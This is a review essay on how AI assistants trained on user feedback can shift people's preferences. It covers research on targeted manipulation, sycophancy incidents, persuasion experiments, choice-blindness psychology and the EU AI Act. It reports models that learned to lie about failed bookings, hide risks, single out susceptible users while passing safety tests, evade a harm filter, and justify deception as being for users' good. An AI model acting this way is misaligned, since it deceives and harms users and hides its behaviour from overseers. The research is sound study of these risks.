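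Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only these numbers can require the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A defender of the model could reply that it needs more information. Diana may have chosen the trainer because she wanted someone to push her, whereas Bob never agreed to that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express preferences about moving from one state of mind to another. If the functions could, Diana's preferences about such changes might distinguish her case from Bob's.

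ParetoUD can also permit too much. Pettigrew's second man prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so ParetoUD would favour getting him to adopt, although he would then value his life far less. The rule doesn't account for this loss because it compares the two options only within each self, though Carroll and colleagues say it guarantees that no self is harmed.

Developers also can't solve the problem by changing how far ahead a system looks. A system with a short horizon has no time to influence people slowly, and it won't give up reward now to change someone for later. But it may also miss the delayed harm it does, as when clickbait gets clicks but gradually loses readers' trust. A system with a longer horizon can take that harm into account, but it also has more time to benefit from a conversion like Bob's.

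### Models that single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to act on an incentive like the one in Bob's case. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

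The conversations were of four kinds, and within a few rounds the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the risks.
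- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

The third kind is close to the reverse of SMOKING. A user might ask whether to start smoking. Williams and colleagues arranged for users who took the harmful step to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Users' satisfaction then rewarded the model for hiding the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic because not everyone would enjoy the experience, but a model might learn to recognise the people who would.

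They tested that possibility in the conversations about harmful habits. Most users now rewarded good advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when this minority made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them from details of their background. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints.

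This makes the behaviour hard to detect. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who looked only at average ratings would also see an improvement, because the susceptible users were pleased and the others had no reason to complain.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often endorsed deceiving users, supposedly for their own good. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produced an answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended anything. But the researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, and it still excused behaviour that training had rewarded as being for the user's own good. An assistant's claim to have acted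 for the user's benefit therefore deserves little weight.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one model. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions.

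### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. People could put a heart on any message from Meta AI, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers built a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then released three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen groups, and each version received at least a million prompts.

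| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, which explains the last column. Messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn to users who had not finished. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

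In the experiment, real users' approval rose while another measure of quality fell. Saying goodbye too often isn't manipulation, though, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's values changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If a warm but false answer earns as many hearts as a true one, training does little to steer the chatbot toward true answers. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving the hearts less weight, and wrote that eliminating it remained an open problem.

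### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

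The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about causation than Meta's experiment.

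The episode is more revealing about how a company can weigh users' approval against other evidence. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

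The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to let behavioural problems block future releases even when user tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to experts who try a model by hand. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

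OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people enjoy for a day and then find hollow. It would not help Alice, whose satisfaction lasts because the assistant has changed what she minds. Measuring satisfaction later brings training closer to the retrospective-endorsement test, but it also gives the system more time to influence that satisfaction.

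### Filters, corrections and hindsight

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies on their own models. First they mixed in standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, so it could mislead a developer. Then, before training, they had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it also taught the model to avoid the filter. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

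Another option is to correct the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that one such correction is the unique best solution, but only by assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. The paper also suggests feedback based on written rules or other AI models, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. Williams and colleagues warn that AI judges also have exploitable weaknesses.

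A more promising remedy, used in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is to show raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a simulated customer choose among three products whose features she can't see. Her true benefit is −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

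When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell below zero. When asked for a television with 8K resolution, it said two of the products had it, though none did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase truthfully said that none had it, and both satisfaction and true benefit rose. Liang and colleagues report that their method also improved both measures in a study with real participants.

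The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on the sales talk. The chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes if she sees what arrives before rating the chatbot. But their model assumes that what she wants stays fixed. If raters in MOVING saw a simulation of the user's life abroad, they would see that she was happy and approve. Hindsight corrects mistaken expectations, as with the television, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change what someone values. The method also depends on how far ahead the simulation runs, since a new smoker may be content for years.

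### Endorsement as one limit among several

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to limit how they do so. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They propose that a system try to improve a person's well-being within several constraints. The person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by her values at the end. The system must not increase factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences, or move those preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone. It should avoid worsening conflicts between her immediate wants and her deeper values, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

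Later endorsement is necessary but not sufficient for influence to be legitimate. The assistant in SMOKING meets the constraint on later endorsement but breaks the one on factual error, because it left the user with a less accurate estimate of her risk. The user in MOVING also approves at the end, but the assistant probably shifted her preferences too far. If its selection of true facts gave her a false idea of how emigrants fare, it also made her beliefs less accurate.

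Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal, and its results depend on two choices that they leave open, namely how much change is too much and what to compare it with. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and admit that comparing people with how they would develop alone is inadequate in cases such as addiction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for systems that learn people's moral preferences. Ideally, these systems should follow legitimate changes and perhaps disregard others, as when someone has stopped considering all the information in front of her. But the data may not show which kind of change has occurred.

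The choice becomes more pressing as systems adapt to individual users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on average preferences serves nobody well, and that developers can manage the risks of lock-in and manipulation by limiting personalisation with universal safety rules. The experiment with the 2 per cent suggests that such rules may be hard to enforce, since the model used the same ability to adapt to users when it picked out the susceptible ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer a user to have, and so don't allow for those preferences to change.

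Another flaw in Kanwal and Tran's endorsement constraint is easier to repair. The constraint applies to what actually happens to a person, so the assistant in HONEST ADVICE would break it through bad luck alone. A system that had to avoid regret caused by bad luck might steer patients away from reasonable risks or talk them out of their disappointment afterwards. It would be better to apply the constraint to the regret patients could expect when they received the advice.

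## How reliable people's later judgements are

A rule that relies on people's later approval works only if people are reasonably good at judging how others have influenced them. Psychologists and AI researchers have studied this, but they have asked people different questions. The table lists four of these questions, with answers the user in SMOKING might give about the assistant that frightened her into quitting.

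| Measure | Question | Her possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | As the conversation ends, was it helpful? | Yes, very |
| Later outcome endorsement | A year on, is she glad she quit? | Yes |
| Endorsement after disclosure | Now that she has read the record, does she accept how the assistant influenced her? | No, it should have told her the truth |
| Regret | Does she wish she had acted differently? | Only that she had quit sooner |

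She could give all four answers without contradicting herself, so we can't infer the answer to one of these questions from a study that asked another. Regret isn't simply the opposite of endorsement, as the unlucky patient in HONEST ADVICE showed, and someone may regret nothing only because she hasn't found out what happened to her.

### Defending choices they never made

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected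 after the experiment. Researchers call this choice blindness. Some people justified their choice by features that only the face they had rejected had.

The effect also appears with moral opinions, which people care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 statements, then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, so someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

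Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Those who thought they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had marked the end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

Results in politics are more mixed. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found that Swedish voters detected at most 22 per cent of the altered answers in a survey about election issues. In *Depolarizing American voters*, American participants corrected only 12 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, though the researchers had moved those answers towards the middle of the scale. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on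 choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina, where it did not change voting intentions as it had in Sweden. People were also less confident about altered answers, even when they didn't notice the change.

These results are a problem for any test that relies on a person's memory of what she used to want. If the user in MOVING says she had always half wanted to leave, she may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Pettigrew's test, which depends on people's views both before and after a nudge, therefore requires a record of their earlier views.

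Some of the apparent blindness may be politeness, however. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. In the version with colour photographs, people objected to 56 per cent of the swaps during the experiment and later identified 83 per cent of the rest. Ten of the 41 participants in this version never objected, and nine of those ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In the version with black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, people later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. In both versions, people's pupils widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they said nothing.

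People who are told about the swaps can guess which choices were swapped, so picking them out afterwards isn't quite the same as noticing them at the time. A swap made by a card trick is also more convincing than one made by a computer, which might have made a mistake. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested.

That doesn't make their spoken approval more trustworthy. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. A user might likewise tell a company that she is happy with its assistant because she thinks the company expects her to say so. This supports the third position, that endorsement counts only under good conditions. One such condition should be that someone other than the influencer asks the question directly.

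All these experiments took minutes, and little depended on the answers. People don't forget a major decision such as emigrating, but they may misremember why they made it and how they felt about it beforehand.

### Liking something because one chose it

Choosing something may also make a person like it more. If so, anyone who influences a choice has an advantage. The user in MOVING, for example, would think a little better of her new city simply because she had chosen it.

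Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with the free-choice experiment. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Their rating of the chosen item usually rises, and their rating of the rejected one falls. The standard explanation is that acting against one's preferences causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, which people relieve by changing their preferences.

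Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two albums at 7, but her ratings are imprecise and she actually likes one at 7.4 and the other at 6.6. She will probably choose the one she likes more, so her choice reveals a preference she already had. When she rates the albums again, the chosen one is more likely to rise to 8 and the other to fall to 6.

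Izuma and Murayama (2013) showed this with a simulation in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Ten simulated people with fixed tastes rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again. Over 10,000 runs, the chosen items still ended up with higher ratings than the rejected ones. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, and that researchers have also found the pattern with designs that should not have the flaw.

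The effect does seem to survive the criticism. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect by the usual standards of psychology, and saw no sign that selective publication explained the result.

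But Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no evidence that choosing changes preferences when real money was at stake. In a large online experiment, they offered people a lottery alongside another that was randomly either plainly better or plainly worse, so whether people took the first lottery depended on chance. People then chose between the first lottery and a new one. They picked the first one about equally often whether they had previously taken it or turned it down.

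This result may not apply to MOVING. Dissonance theory predicts that people's preferences change only when choosing means giving up something they want. Someone who turns down a plainly worse lottery gives up nothing she wants, but someone who emigrates gives up a great deal. Alós-Ferrer and Granic themselves treat choices that involve such sacrifices as a separate question.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, people's ratings of books changed straight after they chose and stayed changed for half an hour. In the other, which used jobs, people showed no change at first, preferred the rejected job after four minutes, preferred the chosen one after 15, and had returned to their original preferences after 90. A researcher who asked only once in the second experiment could therefore have reported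 either regret or endorsement, depending on when they asked.

An effect of 0.4 of a standard deviation would not make someone love a life that suits her badly, and it hardly matters in SMOKING, where quitting is much better for the user than carrying on. It matters more when the options are close, because later outcome endorsement then slightly favours whichever option the influencer pushed. This is a reason to doubt the second position, which treats a person's later endorsement as decisive. Howard's comparison helps because it also depends on whether the person would have been glad of the alternative.

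### Conversations that people rate well

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports experiments with 1,604 people on how flattering models affect personal conflicts. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more.

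In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act against her values. A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. For each of the three harms, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to cause it.

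They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. So immediate ratings did not reveal the danger, and much the same happened before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and most still did, though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values. Many of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues report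 phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers treated regret as one sign that someone had acted against her values, so those users' low ratings aren't surprising. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. If a chatbot has successfully misled someone, she doesn't know she has anything to regret.

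The users who regretted their messages lend some support to the second position, because their later judgement corrected their earlier enthusiasm. Many had seen the message lead to an argument or a rejection. The users who believed in conspiracies had no such correction, and their approval shows why the third position counts people's endorsement only if they know the relevant facts.

Sharma and colleagues measured immediate ratings and quickly expressed regret, but not what people thought months later. Their study covers only one company's chatbot, Claude, and only users who chose to give a rating. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude.

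### The same result from different methods

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well a model could change people's minds and how often it used manipulative tactics to do so. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one answer. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one answer. The researchers also instructed it to use tactics such as stirring up fear or guilt in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

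In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it didn't. Yet it changed people's beliefs about equally often with and without the instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, and disparaging other people with more, but these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference.

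Two people could therefore end up with the same new opinion, one after mostly fair argument and the other after scaremongering, and both could be glad of it. We couldn't tell from their gladness which of them the model had manipulated. This supports the first position's claim that we have to examine the method itself, and the third position's requirement of process endorsement. Akbulut and colleagues similarly measure harm from the process separately from harm from the outcome.

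The researchers took all their measurements, including whether people found the model helpful and knowledgeable, straight after the conversation and before telling participants about the deception. An AI model counted the tactics, and the researchers had checked its counting against human judgements only for the policy studies.

A second experiment gives reason to doubt that people can judge the method by rereading the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the UK and the US ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user depend on it, or well-meaning. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

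Shen and colleagues then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs had changed. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but they still made large errors.

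Even the full record in SMOKING and MOVING shows the user what the assistant said but not how much each message affected her. She might approve of a tactic that changed her mind because she thinks it had no effect on her. The evidence for this is indirect, since Shen and colleagues tested software and did not ask people to judge their own transcripts. They also did not check whether the changes in belief lasted beyond the session.

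### What people say once they know

The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* shows how much a person's judgement can depend on what she knows. Its 488 participants sought advice from an AI model with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. For about half of them, chosen at random, the screen began to label the model's tactics and reveal its aims after its third reply. As a result, their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's goal than those of the other participants, and they thought the advice more biased and the model less ethical.

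At the end, the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again. This is close to a test of endorsement after disclosure. But the researchers asked only whether the advice was accurate, balanced, biased and helpful, and whether people would act on it. They didn't ask whether people minded how the model had treated them.

The labels also called the model's replies manipulative, and a summary described what a healthier assistant would have done. A participant who then condemned the model may have been following the label, just as Milgram's volunteers may have been following his description of the experiment as worthwhile. Finding out what people think of a method requires describing it to them without praising or condemning it.

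Such a record would be hard to produce outside an experiment. The labels in the experiment were accurate because they came from the model's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The third position depends on such a record, which nobody can yet supply reliably for most AI systems.

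Disclosure may also leave some false beliefs in place. In *Debriefing works*, researchers showed people made-up news stories and later told them they were false. At a follow-up, the average rating of how true the stories were had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6. Even after a similar improvement, the user in SMOKING might still be somewhat too afraid of a heart attack when she judges the assistant that exaggerated the risk.

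People who learn of a hidden influence sometimes reject it. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. In some comments the AI posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. Many users were furious, the moderators complained to the university, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

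Milgram's volunteers were much more forgiving, but they had agreed to take part in an experiment and heard about the deception from Milgram himself, whereas the Reddit users had not agreed to take part and heard about it from moderators who objected. The Reddit users' anger supports the first position, because they had come to the forum to have their views challenged and still objected to the method. However, their comments don't show how everyone affected felt. The people who complained may not be the ones whose views the AI had changed, and some of those it did persuade may not have objected.

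### A study that would test the matter directly

None of these studies followed people for months after a real decision, told them how someone had influenced it, and asked what they thought of that influence. Such a study would need a decision that people care about but can reverse, such as whether to spend a year taking a language class or learning an instrument at home.

Volunteers would agree in advance that an AI adviser might give them one-sided advice and that they would learn the details later. Before meeting the adviser, they would write down what they wanted from the year, which option they preferred and which kinds of influence they would accept. Researchers would then not have to rely on the volunteers' memories of their earlier views. They could also use the written answers to judge which option suited each person better by her own standards. Someone who mainly wanted to meet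 people, for example, would probably do better in the language class.

The researchers would then assign each volunteer at random to one of three groups:

- honest advice about both options;
- slanted advice in favour of the option that suits her better;
- slanted advice in favour of the option that suits her worse.

Volunteers would rate the conversation when it ended. After three months and again after a year, someone unconnected with the adviser would ask whether they were glad of their choice and whether they regretted anything. They would read a neutral account of how the adviser had influenced them only after the second interview. The interviewer would then ask again about the result and separately about the method, and repeat both questions a few months later to see whether the answers were stable.

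The most important comparison is between the two groups that received slanted advice. If the people steered towards the worse option were almost as glad as those steered towards the better one, their gladness would be weak evidence, which would count heavily against the second position. If they were much less glad, later endorsement would be better evidence than its critics think. If the difference appeared only after people had read the account, that would favour the third position. The first position doesn't depend on what people later think, so no result could refute it, but the study could show whether people mind slanted advice even when it has served them well.

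The study could be a manageable size. Suppose 75 per cent of one group were glad and 65 per cent of the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 330 people in each group to answer the final questions. They would have to work hard to keep in touch with people who gave up their course, since these people may have the most to regret. The volunteers would also be more wary than ordinary users, because they would know that the adviser might be biased.

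A year of evening classes is unlikely to change anyone's values as much as emigrating does, and it would be unethical for researchers to trick people into moving abroad. But some countries award visas by lottery, so researchers could interview applicants before the draw and again several years later, and compare winners with losers. If the winners were glad they had left and the losers were glad they had stayed, the approval of someone like the user in MOVING would be very weak evidence that her assistant had steered her well.

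## Rules for AI systems that influence millions of people

A friend who slants the facts about emigrating influences one person. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so a slant in its chatbot could affect more people in a week than any human adviser meets in a lifetime. Besides repeating the same wrong many times, influence at this scale creates harms that no single adviser could cause, and it weakens some excuses that a single adviser might have.

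### What scale adds

Suppose a million people want advice about emigrating, and a thousand human advisers each see a thousand of them. Every adviser has a slant that changes the decisions of 20 clients, but each is as likely to lean towards staying as towards moving. Their slants mostly cancel out, and the number of emigrants typically differs by about 600 from what fair advice would have produced. If one AI system with an equally strong slant towards moving advises everyone instead, it influences each person no more than a human adviser would, but 20,000 more people emigrate than with fair advice.

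Newspapers have long been able to slant the facts for millions of readers at once, but anyone can read a newspaper and respond to it. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a rival can't easily respond to them or even find out that they are slanted.

The adviser in SMOKING could argue that he knew this user wanted to stop and had good reason to think she wouldn't mind his method. A company whose system gives ten million smokers an exaggerated figure for the risk can't say this about all of them. If 90 per cent later accept the method, a million people still object, and the other nine million can't waive those objections for them. Rare harms also become predictable at this scale. If the false figure has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a smoker a severe mental crisis, a doctor who uses it once will probably do no such harm, but the company should expect about 100 crises.

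Scale also makes it harder to know what people would have thought without the influence, which Howard's comparison of possible futures depends on. If nearly everyone uses the same few systems, the friends whom the user in MOVING consults may have heard the same slanted news. A company can keep some basis for comparison by withholding a new feature from a random group of users. But this won't reveal a slant that every version shares, and people in the group will still talk to people outside it.

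### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the position the model argued for. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

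Personalisation added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade them by knowing them well. The models had each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and political party. An assistant that has talked to someone for months has far more information about them, so this result may not apply to MOVING. A system can also use personal information to choose whom to mislead, like the model that singled out 2 per cent of its users.

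*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people who could win large cash prizes. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can provide in a few minutes.

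Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So one conversation is unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. But people return to their assistants every week, and these experiments don't show what a year of conversations with the same slant would do.

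### Whether true evidence did the work

If AI models change people's minds by giving them good evidence, much of their influence is rational persuasion and needs no excuse. The best-known study suggesting that they do is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an experiment with 2,190 participants. In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the study's public data and inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and *Science* was still checking them. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist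 Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

To find out why such conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) then changed one feature at a time and measured how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| The model argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
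| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the first, though the experiment would probably have missed differences smaller than about six points. Evidence and reasoning seem to account for most of the effect. They aren't the whole explanation, because *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that AI could also reduce belief in theories about very recent events, when there was little evidence to cite.

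In the fourth version, telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds made little difference to its influence, whereas in the DISARM experiment, revealing a harmful hidden aim removed most of the model's influence. A rule requiring disclosure of persuasive aims might therefore greatly weaken manipulators while barely affecting honest persuaders. The comparison is imperfect because the labels in the DISARM experiment also criticised the model's tactics.

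False evidence can persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was free to lie then argued for or against the theory. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, although fact-checking classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

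The standard GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories. But when the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, and still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against one. A rule about how the model could argue removed most of its ability to mislead people but little of its ability to correct them. The model still made some false claims, but the remaining effect suggests that a model can also mislead people with mostly accurate claims, as the assistant in MOVING did.

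People can't be relied on to make this correction themselves. In the debating experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Developers may also unintentionally make the problem worse. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a developer could insist on accuracy without losing much honest persuasion.

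### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a system only if it meets every condition in the table.

| Condition | SMOKING | MOVING |
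|---|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, a false figure and hidden facts | Probably, if a slanted choice of true facts is enough |
| Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Probably, since the risk was central to her decision | Probably, since she heard almost nothing about what emigrants lose |
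| It causes someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if she would have carried on smoking | Yes, if she would have stayed |
| It causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not, since quitting is good for her | Unclear |

SMOKING therefore probably falls outside the ban, even though the assistant behaved badly. But the last condition also covers harm that is reasonably likely. If the assistant gave ten million smokers the same false figure, and this was likely to drive some of them to a crisis, the company could be breaking the law even though this user was better off.

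Lawyers disagree about how much intention matters under the EU's ban on manipulative AI. The European Commission published guidelines two days after the ban took effect, but they do not bind the courts (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (Privacy World, 2025) reads them as applying the ban only when a provider or deployer intends significant harm, and suggests that manipulation for a user's benefit may be permitted. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (Future of Privacy Forum) concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

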